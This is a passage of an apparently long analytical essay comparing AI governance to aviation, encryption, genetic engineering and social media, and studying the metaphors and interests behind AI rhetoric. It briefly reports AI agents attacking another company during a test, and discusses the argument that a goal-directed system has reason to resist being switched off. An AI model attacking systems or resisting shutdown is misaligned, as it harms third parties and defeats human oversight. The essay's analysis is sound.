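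Altman's version of the comparison, however, omits that the NTSB can demand evidence and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they want a federal investigator with powers like the NTSB's. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey that would create a board with subpoena powers and a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. The bill focuses on cybersecurity.

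Certification is harder to copy than investigation. Aviation software rules require thorough documentation and independent checks, and engineers trace each requirement through to the design, but nobody writes a requirement for each of the billions of numbers in a language model. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) concludes that traditional certification can't cope with opaque and unpredictable systems, so the problem exists even inside aviation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that AI may gain unforeseen capabilities and may be dangerous during development. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, a risk that unfinished aeroplanes don't pose.

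The most important difference is that people can learn from an accident only if they survive it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* gives a worldwide rate of one airline accident per two million flights. At that rate, 20 million flights a year would mean ten accidents a year for ever. If safety work halved the rate every year, the total would never exceed 20:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20

The aviation industry can survive 20 crashes and learn from each one. If a single AI accident could kill everyone, a falling accident rate would be little comfort, because nobody would be left to learn from that accident. Aviation is therefore a good model for the accidents Altman described but a poor one for existential risk.

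### The internet and encryption

The American government left the internet largely to its engineers but tried hard to control encryption. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) treats the early internet as a possible best case and encryption as a cautionary tale.

The Defense Department paid for much of the early research on the internet. Engineers worked out the technical standards in notes they circulated openly for comment. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran a central network and encouraged companies to build their own, and in 1995 the government handed the infrastructure to private firms. The government was a funder and an early customer, but it mostly let the engineers decide how the system should work.

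This also somewhat reduced the government's control. The engineers' standards body once refused an American request to change the internet's protocols to give officials easier lawful access to communications. Vermeer also suggests that censorship might have been harder for authoritarian governments if the system that matches website names to addresses had been designed differently.

Some people want similar openness for AI. A 2023 statement published by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" as the way to make AI safe. Vermeer replies that the internet's founders saw no obvious threat to human life, whereas people have associated AI with such threats from the beginning. An open culture also depends on people sharing its values, and rivals in a race may not share them.

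Encryption began as a government activity. In the 1970s, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared the technique would spread. It failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research, and a warning that a conference might break arms-export rules led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency tried talking to researchers in public instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review.

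The agreement didn't last. For two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones, just as banks and online shops were beginning to need them. An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra binary digit doubles the possibilities. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test every key of 40 binary digits in about 18 minutes, but it would need around 10²² years to test every key of 128 digits:

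2⁴⁰ / 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds

2¹²⁸ / 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds

If the NSA can break a weak form of encryption, criminals may be able to break it too. In 1996 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and free-speech cases weakened the export controls, and within a few years the government had largely dismantled them. By then American firms had apparently lost sales abroad, and weak "export-grade" options had left security holes that were still causing problems in 2015.

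Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, probably the ones who most worried the government, could still get it. He warns governments against AI policies that depend on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

That warning is most convincing for weights that a company has already released. A good programmer can build an encryption program from a published description, but reproducing an advanced model's weights from an article takes a great deal of computing power. Encryption also posed smaller dangers than people fear from AI, so a delay that was hardly worth having in the 1990s might be worth more now.

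### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer. Leading scientists halted their own experiments. In 1974 a committee asked colleagues around the world to pause some kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. Critics thought this overcautious, but the biologist Paul Berg, who had led the committee and so was not a neutral witness, later wrote that all university and industrial laboratories had observed the pause.

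In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to lift the pause. They included lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists. They agreed that the work should resume under restrictions, with tighter containment for riskier experiments, and the United States adopted this approach in its guidelines.

Vermeer attributes this success to a small group of researchers who largely agreed about the risks and kept to technical questions. They also worked with physical cell cultures in laboratories that already had rules. He finds no similar agreement among AI researchers.

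The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit group concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers to Asilomar in 2017 and published a set of principles. These were broad aims, and no company had stopped work while waiting for them. The 1975 meeting at Asilomar, by contrast, had ended a pause already in force and set conditions for particular experiments. According to Vermeer, even many of the signatories ignored the institute's 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments. He thought a pause was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, but that a frightening incident might change this.

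The incidents of 2026 have partly tested that idea. In September, Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the pace of AI development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told developers to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, The News International reports. The biologists of 1974 did pause without waiting for permission, but a biologist who stopped for a year might lose a publication, while an AI company could lose its investors and customers. Altman complained about companies that promise to slow down only if others do.

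The precedent from genetic engineering became less encouraging in 2018, when a Chinese scientist claimed to have made the first gene-edited babies to try to protect them from HIV. He had broken Chinese regulations and received a three-year prison sentence. Other researchers had known about his work and hadn't stopped him. In 2019, scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on such editing, but many of their leading colleagues said a moratorium was unnecessary and unhelpful.

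By then, more people had an interest in gene editing, more money was at stake, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety. The debate over AI resembles this later dispute more than the one Asilomar settled.

### Social media

People who compare AI with social media usually argue that lawmakers waited too long to regulate social media. American senators have said so in hearings on AI, and so has Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns about technology's effects on society. In their view, companies put their products in front of billions of people, including children, before anyone knew the effects, and by the time the harm was visible the companies were too powerful to regulate easily.

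Altman also treats social media as a warning. *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, an article by 赵 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that he said in September 2026 that short videos were dangerous though not inherently evil, and that he didn't let his children watch them. He thinks parents, companies and governments share the responsibility. But he also maintained that AI companies can improve their models safely without outside compulsion, and governments assumed much the same about social media.

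The argument that governments should have acted earlier faces what Vermeer calls the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge. The harms of a new technology are hard to see while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change. A legislator in 2006 who wanted to protect teenagers online might have written a law about strangers in chat rooms and missed the software that chooses the next video. This is a reason to begin with rules that produce information, such as a duty to report incidents, and to keep the rules easy to revise.

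The comparison with social media is weakest on the kind of harm. Social media's effects on young people are gradual and hard to separate from everything else in their lives, so researchers still argue about how large they are. An AI system that attacks a hospital's computers would do sudden and obvious damage. Governments might respond to such an attack faster than they did to social media, but they would have less time to correct a mistake.

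The lesson people draw from the internet also depends on when they end the story. Social media companies grew up on the lightly regulated internet that Vermeer describes as a possible best case. Ending in 1999 gives a precedent for leaving AI alone, but people who continue to 2019 may conclude that AI should be regulated.

### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people already wanted to apply the policies for those technologies to AI. He also wanted cases that differed from one another. He summarised how governments and researchers had handled each technology, then compared it with generative AI.

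| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe policy at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer leaves biological weapons out of the comparison.

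He concludes that agreement on norms matters a great deal, that physical things are far easier to control than information, and that governments need to work with private companies. His policy advice depends on how AI develops. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear inspection system may work. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers the biologists' approach to the NSA's.

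The advice is reasonable, but people disagree about AI policy largely because they disagree about which of these descriptions is true. The same model can also fit one description while a company is training it and another once its weights are stolen or published.

Four cases also can't establish that agreement causes success. The biologists at Asilomar may have agreed because they faced an easier problem, in which case telling AI companies to seek agreement won't make their problem easier. Vermeer is cautious about this himself, concluding that AI is like all of his examples and none of them.

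RAND has also used history in a way that depends less on close resemblance. At a June 2024 workshop, described in RAND (2025), participants imagined a future they wanted and worked out how the world might get there, using history to aid their imagination. This method can produce new ideas, but it doesn't show how likely they are to work.

### The precedents people forget

People remember technologies that transformed the world or caused a disaster, so the cases that come to mind are a biased sample. Suppose that people once called 1,000 inventions revolutionary, and that 25 of them really did transform the world or cause a disaster. If people now remember all 25 but only ten of the others, the big successes and disasters make up most of what they remember, although they were rare:

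25 / 35 ≈ 71% of the inventions people remember

25 / 1,000 = 2.5% of all the inventions

The figures are invented, but they show that a list of famous precedents can't establish how often a much-discussed technology changes the world. They aren't grounds for predicting that AI will disappoint, because there is direct evidence about AI.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* claims that institutions absorb every upheaval and supports this with such a list, whose seven events include the invention of writing, the printing press, the Black Death and the internet. But an invention that had wiped out humanity could not appear on the list, because nobody would have been left to write it. Past survival is therefore weaker evidence of future survival than it seems.

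Vermeer's choice of cases has a related bias because he examines comparisons people already make. This is a good way to test popular arguments but not to find neglected ones.

Human cloning is one of these neglected cases. Vermeer gives it a single sentence, in which he calls it a failure of international governance because countries could not agree on the ethics. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a baby. Restraint has lasted without the international agreement that his other cases might suggest it needs. The case shows that people don't inevitably build whatever seems possible. It is less encouraging for AI, because a cloned child would give an army or a company no advantage, and there is little demand for one.

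In the 1960s, President Kennedy forecast that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. This may be a case of exaggerated fear. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. The forecast shows that experts' gloomy predictions can be wrong. But governments had worked hard to stop it from coming true, so it does not show that people would have been equally safe if they had ignored the warning.

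## Who uses which comparison, and to what end?

President Kennedy forecast the spread of nuclear weapons while arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. His listeners could take the forecast seriously and still ask why he made it. People who compare AI with bombs, steam engines or film robots usually want something too, such as a contract, a law or a slower pace of research.

### A method for finding the interest

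In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) builds on Entman's account of framing to offer a way to work out what a metaphor is for. He complains that scholars of political language tend to invent new categories for every study. One finds "conflict" where another finds "battle", which makes their results hard to compare.

To make a common list, Stone sorted 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database into groups with similar imagery. He then went through 82 studies of political language and revised the groups until every metaphor had a place. The resulting 49 frames include broad ones, such as WAR, MACHINE and JOURNEY, and narrower versions, such as JOURNEY/RACE.

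An analyst sorts the figurative language in a speech into frames and asks what those frames emphasise and hide. They then consider who is speaking, who would benefit, and which frames are missing. For example, a minister who speaks of AI only as a race has no easy way to discuss a system that nobody should build.

The phrase "arms race" combines two frames, WAR and RACE. Both involve an opponent, but they encourage different policies. In a war, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the frame can justify extreme measures and military spending. It can also rally people against a serious threat. A race has rules and a finish line, so the frame encourages speed and draws attention away from what happens after somebody wins, though it may also encourage competitors to follow the rules.

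Stone's examples are loose phrases such as "we're being blitzed by open-source models", but his categories also fit things that prominent people said in 2025.

| Speaker | Comparison | Frame | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, July | America started the "AI race" and will win it | JOURNEY/RACE | Go faster |
| Trump, in the same speech | AI is a "beautiful baby" | RELATIONSHIPS/FAMILY | Let it grow without foolish rules |
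| Geoffrey Hinton, April | AI is a cute tiger cub | ANIMAL/BEAST | Make sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up |
| Hinton, August | A baby can control its more intelligent mother | RELATIONSHIPS/FAMILY | Build AI that cares about people |
| Dario Amodei, April | Nobody can stop the bus, but people can steer it | MACHINE/TRANSIT | Make AI safer while it advances |

Trump compared AI to a baby and Americans to its parents, while Hinton compared humanity to the baby. Labeling both comparisons "family" would hide their disagreement about who will be in charge. Amodei's bus comparison also leaves out the possibility of braking, though he proposed slowing down in September 2026.

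Stone concedes that he used only English-language studies and that researchers still need to check whether different people would sort the same metaphors the same way. An analyst who looks for an interest behind a metaphor also risks finding the one he already suspected. A metaphor can suit a speaker's interests even if he chose it because he thinks it is true.

### What the speakers want

Sam Altman has used several comparisons, and most of them make AI sound both enormous and manageable. In a June 2025 post called *The Gentle Singularity*, he said "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach. The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who promised in 1954 that electricity would be too cheap to meter. Nuclear power stations turned out to be expensive, so the phrase is an odd precedent for a promise of abundance.

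In April 2026 Altman compared the policies needed for superintelligence to the New Deal, President Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that OpenAI published a 13-page paper in which it said the world must rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. Critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The comparison suits OpenAI, because the Depression was already under way when Roosevelt took office and his job was to deal with the damage. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, and governments could still decide how companies may build it. But a tax reform may be a good idea even if the company proposing it wants to avoid other rules.

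In January 2026, Amodei argued for export controls by comparing the sale of advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. His company, Anthropic, could benefit from the controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang opposes strict controls, and his company, Nvidia, makes the chips. Both men hold positions that suit their businesses, so we can't settle the dispute by asking who profits.

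Trump also cares what the technology is called. In the July 2025 speech he said he disliked the word "artificial" and that AI was really "genius", and his administration now prefers to call it "super intelligence". Safety researchers use that word for something they fear, but Trump makes it sound like a national achievement. Officials such as his adviser David Sacks can also use the race comparison to answer the September 2026 calls for a slower pace, since slowing down in a race means losing. But winning won't help a country much if it can't control what it has built.

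Pope Leo XIV's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution suits the Church, which has taught about industrial labour since 1891 and can claim some authority on the subject. The Church has less experience of checking computer systems. The appeal for the "disarmament" of AI that accompanied his first encyclical uses the language of arms control, so even a speaker with no financial stake in AI may need one comparison for jobs and another for weapons.

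Some critics of the industry make comparisons about AI companies rather than the technology. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao likens the companies to colonial empires that take other people's resources and labour. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call the whole business a swindle in *The AI Con* (2025). Maureen Dowd's use of "To Serve Man" is also about the companies. Every useful AI product weakens the swindle comparison, because a swindler sells something that doesn't work as promised. The empire comparison can still hold if AI keeps improving, since an empire can exploit people with technology that works.

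### Does fear sell?

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared people who worry about AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that people who turn on the light to look at AI find a real and mysterious creature. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

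Sacks's objection has a sound economic basis. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of that revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. If a frightening comparison persuades lawmakers to pass such a rule, the large company may welcome the rule because it ruins small competitors. Stella Biderman makes a similar complaint about nuclear-style rules.

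But this depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Amodei pointed out to Sacks that startups are among Anthropic's customers and that a Californian safety law the company supported makes allowances for smaller firms. The law, passed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large AI companies also don't all act as if they expect to profit from regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund a political group that campaigns against many state AI laws. So the charge is plausible for a licence that every developer must buy, but much weaker for a rule that applies only to the largest developers.

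A second version of the charge is that fear works as advertising. If a company says its product might one day threaten humanity, an investor may conclude that the product is extraordinarily powerful. That impression can help an AI company because it is asking investors to pay for abilities that its systems don't yet have.

In their April 2026 investigation of Altman for *The New Yorker*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on an apparent attempt to use fear in this way. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises the story. After an adviser presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI could instead make money from the rivalry among the great powers, China and Russia among them, perhaps by getting their governments to outbid each other. In PC Gamer's words, the plan would have presented the company as "a kind of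 nuclear weapon" that governments had better invest in.

Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the plan a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would need to fund the company. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries can each pay OpenAI $2 billion. If only one pays, it gains an advantage worth $5 billion and the other loses the same amount. If both pay, each has spent $2 billion and neither gains an advantage.

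| | Rival refuses | Rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| Your country refuses | $0 | −$5 billion |
| Your country pays | +$3 billion | −$2 billion |

Each country does better by paying, whatever the other does. So both pay, each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had refused, and OpenAI collects $4 billion. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the countries pay out of fear of each other.

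OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage countries to cooperate. *The New Yorker* says it reviewed documents from the time, and reports that executives liked the plan but dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Clark now works for a competitor, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the reporters didn't rely on him alone. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discuss the plan as a national security concern. The reporting is good evidence that some people at OpenAI considered selling AI through fear. But the company never carried out the plan, and we can't tell from the story whether its later warnings were sincere.

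Even an insincere warning can be true. A burglar-alarm salesman may exaggerate the number of burglaries in your street, but burglars exist, and you can ask the police. If a seller would give the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning is very weak evidence, and you need evidence from someone else. Some warnings about AI come from people who weren't selling it. Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, decades before chatbots were sold, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Their independence doesn't make them right, but it means their warnings aren't advertising.

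### "Science fiction" as an answer

Huang said on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world, and that executives who ask governments for regulation are acting in their own interest. He also argued that so much pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer.

That last point is an argument, and someone could test it by looking at where the money goes. "Science fiction" becomes an argument only when the speaker says what is wrong with the warning. An idea's appearance in a novel is very weak evidence for or against it. In the 1930s, someone could fairly have said that Leo Szilard had read too much H. G. Wells, but Szilard was right about the bomb. Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars, which hasn't happened.

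A fair critic could use "science fiction" to mean only that a film is not evidence. Anyone who believes AI will turn on them only because they have seen it happen in a film has no good reason for the belief, and it is worth telling them so. The remedy is to check whether the belief has other support. Even without HAL, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. A much better objection than "science fiction" would address that reasoning, for example by arguing that language models don't pursue goals steadily enough for it to apply.

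Even people who warn about AI find the science fiction label embarrassing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei criticised some earlier warnings for off-putting language that recalled religion or science fiction. Yet he opened the same essay with a scene from the film *Contact* (1997), in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He uses the scene to pose a question, but his argument about AI doesn't depend on it.

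The word "adolescence" suggests a difficult stage that normally ends in adulthood, and nothing about AI guarantees that outcome. The comparison also suits someone who is building the technology, because it likens further development to growing up, which nobody proposes to prevent.

### What the builders read

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, makes a different complaint about science fiction, which is that technology's leaders have taken too much of it to heart. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), which she discussed in an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, she examines the old dream of government by machine. She thinks the "artificial state" arose mostly by accident in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but that a few men who run huge companies now want to replace democratic government with private platforms they control.

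According to Lepore, men such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Altman speak nostalgically about their boyhood books, especially classic science fiction by writers like Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Jeff Bezos gave a high-school graduation speech about *Star Trek*. Lepore argues that these men draw on a narrow range of stories and miss the politics in them. In her view, they would read Wells's *The War of the Worlds* as "an instruction manual" for conquering planets, although Wells was a socialist who opposed imperialism.

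AI builders do borrow from fiction. Altman praised *Her* for anticipating how people would use AI, well before he posted its title to promote ChatGPT's new voice. Musk named his chatbot Grok after a word in a Heinlein novel, and his rocket company named its landing ships after spacecraft in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* books. Banks was a socialist who imagined a society without money, so the use of his ships' names by the company of one of the richest men in history fits Lepore's argument better than her own example from Wells.

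Amodei is harder to fit into her account. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he discusses Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a visitor from the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal society at its own game. Amodei concludes that fairness and cooperation can win even in a contest designed to reward ruthlessness. He has recognized the novel's politics, though one can find his conclusion naive in the head of a company competing for customers.

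It is also difficult to show that the books caused the beliefs. Millions of children read Asimov and grew up without wanting to replace elections, and a boy who already likes the idea of clever engineers running things may choose books that agree with him. Szilard's case is clearer because he described Wells's influence on him and we know what he did next. To make a similar case about Musk or Altman, we would need to identify a decision that one of them made differently because of a story. The choice of a voice for ChatGPT might qualify, but a claim about a plan to replace democracy would need much more evidence than a favourite film.

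Lepore also traces Musk's ideas to the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to govern without elections, money or politicians. People would have numbers instead of names, and the engineers would distribute goods through something like a universal basic income. Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, led the movement in Canada, where the government later outlawed it. But Haldeman died when Musk was two, so the family connection by itself is weak evidence of influence. The resemblance between the technocrats' plans and today's promises that machines will bring abundance and end the need to work is stronger evidence.

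### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire but hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that, according to investigators, he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" and his opposition to AI companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* alleges that he travelled to the city to kill Altman.

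Some reporters connected the attack with Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). The Free Press, which had spoken to the man in January, found him using the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on a chat server called Stop AI. In the novel, the Butlerian Jihad is an ancient revolt after which people destroyed their thinking machines and banned new ones. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* reports the same name, and adds that a moderator on a server run by the campaign group PauseAI had warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and posted about 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

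His username suggests that he knew the novel or the phrase, but it doesn't show that *Dune* led him to act. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer attributes his behaviour to acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Prosecutors had not proved a motive in court by then, so blaming either *Dune* or AI warnings was a guess.

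The attack still became part of the argument over comparisons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). He asked people to tone down their language, but also called fear of AI justified and said much of the criticism came from sincere concern.

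Altman was more careful than some of his defenders. If talk of extinction is enough to make someone responsible for an attack, he shares the blame, because he signed the 2023 statement that compared the danger with nuclear war. People who believe the danger is real can't be expected to keep quiet, but they can say what they want others to do. The 2023 statement did that, and the head of the Future of Life Institute said after the attack that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Someone who compares AI executives to mass murderers and suggests no peaceful remedy runs a greater risk that a listener will turn to violence.

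## Do these comparisons change what the public thinks?

After the attack on his home, Sam Altman wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure that power and have mostly found small effects.

A comparison might get people to pay attention to AI, change how dangerous they think it is, win their support for a policy, or change what they do. It can have one of these effects without the others. Someone can click on an article about killer robots without believing it, or believe it and still oppose a ban, or support a ban and never mention it to a politician.

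### Beasts and viruses

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 American students a short report on an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The rest of the report, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 a year, was the same for everyone.

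The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Of those who had read about a beast, 74 per cent recommended enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who had read about a virus. The others mostly wanted to find the causes of crime or improve schools and jobs. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 per cent pointed to the metaphor, while most pointed to the statistics.

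In later experiments with American adults online, a single word ("beast" or "virus") in a report's opening sentence was enough to affect people's responses. The word made no difference when people instead gave a synonym for it and then read a report with no metaphor. When people chose what to investigate next, 40 per cent of those who read "beast" in the first sentence wanted to know more about the police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who read "virus" there. There was no such gap when the metaphor was in the last sentence.

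Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret what they read next. For example, the report said that the city's defence systems had weakened, which means something different if a beast is attacking than if a disease is spreading. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own.

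Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the test with Dutch and American adults and added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The first three had little more than a one in four chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth much larger, with 1,026 people.

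In two of the experiments they also asked for people's views before the report. Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime, whichever word they saw. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average went from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. People seem to have reacted to the news that crime was rising. (The earlier question was about the country's top ten cities and the later one about the city in the report, so the two aren't perfectly comparable.)

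Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the scoring was out of date. Both teams had counted one of the five policies, a neighbourhood watch programme, as enforcement. In 2011 Americans had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but by 2014 they placed it at 37. Once Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the "beast" readers favoured enforcement slightly more, as predicted.

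| Experiment | People | Extra support for enforcement after "beast" |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, vivid phrases, people's own suggestions | 485 | 18 points |
| 2011, one word, people's own suggestions | 253 | 17 points |
| Steen and colleagues' largest, first choice, old scoring | 350 | −6 points |
| The same answers, new scoring | 350 | 5 points |
| 2015, choice of five policies, new scoring | 526 | 5 points |
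| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 8 points |

(The 350 people are those in the largest experiment who read the original report with one of the two metaphors.)

The new scoring is reasonable, but an effect that changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer out of five isn't very solid. The experiment with two policies is a better test because it left out the neighbourhood watch. Given a choice between more street patrols and better education, 61 per cent of the "beast" readers chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent of the "virus" readers.

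In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the original experiment with 115 German speakers. They call the result a successful replication, but the difference was statistically significant only when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. The original study had included such answers.

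### Why the effects are small

The later estimates may be smaller partly because the early ones were too high. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap *d* between two percentages that average *p*:

people per group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For the gap of about eight points between patrols and education, this gives:

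16 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 0.076² ≈ 680

That experiment had about 260 people in each group. A study of that size will often miss a real effect of eight points, and when it does find one, chance has often exaggerated its size. The true gap may therefore be even smaller.

People's existing opinions also affect their answers. In the same experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap of 22 points. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor made more difference than party did, but by 2015 party made more difference. One word in a paragraph of alarming figures is unlikely to change a long-held opinion of the police. Studies that pool many metaphor experiments likewise find a small average effect on persuasion, with large differences between experiments.

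A small effect can still matter, since a five-point shift would decide many elections. Outside the laboratory, people may hear the same comparison hundreds of times, which could strengthen its effect, or hear a rival one straight afterwards, which could cancel it. The crime experiments didn't test either possibility, because people answered a few minutes after reading a single report.

The results also may not apply to AI. Most people know less about AI than about crime, so a comparison might influence them more. But a reader who has never thought about AI policy may also fail to see what a comparison implies. Calling crime a beast readily suggests caging it, while comparing AI to electricity could suggest a safety code, a public utility or nothing at all.

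### Killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction influences support for a policy. Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public.

In a study published in 2018, Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the questions about the weapons mentioned "killer robots". Half of the people answered these questions after saying which science-fiction films and programmes they had seen, and the other half answered them first. Young and Carpenter write in Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the public as a whole.

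People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions, but they could not randomise how many films people had watched. Fans may oppose the weapons because of the films, or because people who like science fiction also read more about technology. The result for the most devoted fans also comes from a small part of the sample, so it needs to be replicated.

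Young and Carpenter found no overall effect from reminding people about *The Terminator*. With 500 people in each half of the survey, the rule of thumb puts the smallest gap they could reliably detect at about nine points. They can therefore rule out a large effect, but they could have missed a shift of four or five points, like the one the crime metaphors perhaps produced.

Giving people a reason to support a technology may change their views more than giving it a frightening name. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rises when the question presents them as more necessary. Describing the weapon as necessary gives people an argument for it, while calling it a killer robot tells them nothing new, because a machine that kills people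 was already frightening.

Carpenter thinks the label "killer robots" seems to affect media coverage of the campaign, even though it doesn't make the public more hostile to the weapons. If so, it could still help the campaigners, because readers would learn from the coverage that a ban is under discussion, and many of them may already want one.

### What people believe about the risks

Young and Carpenter's survey covered one kind of weapon. In *Scary Robots*, a British survey published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned the four hopes and four fears from Cave and Dihal's study of AI stories into short statements. They asked a sample of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the population, whether they had heard each idea, how they felt about it and whether it was likely to come true. Those who had never heard of AI skipped these questions.

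| Statement about AI | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
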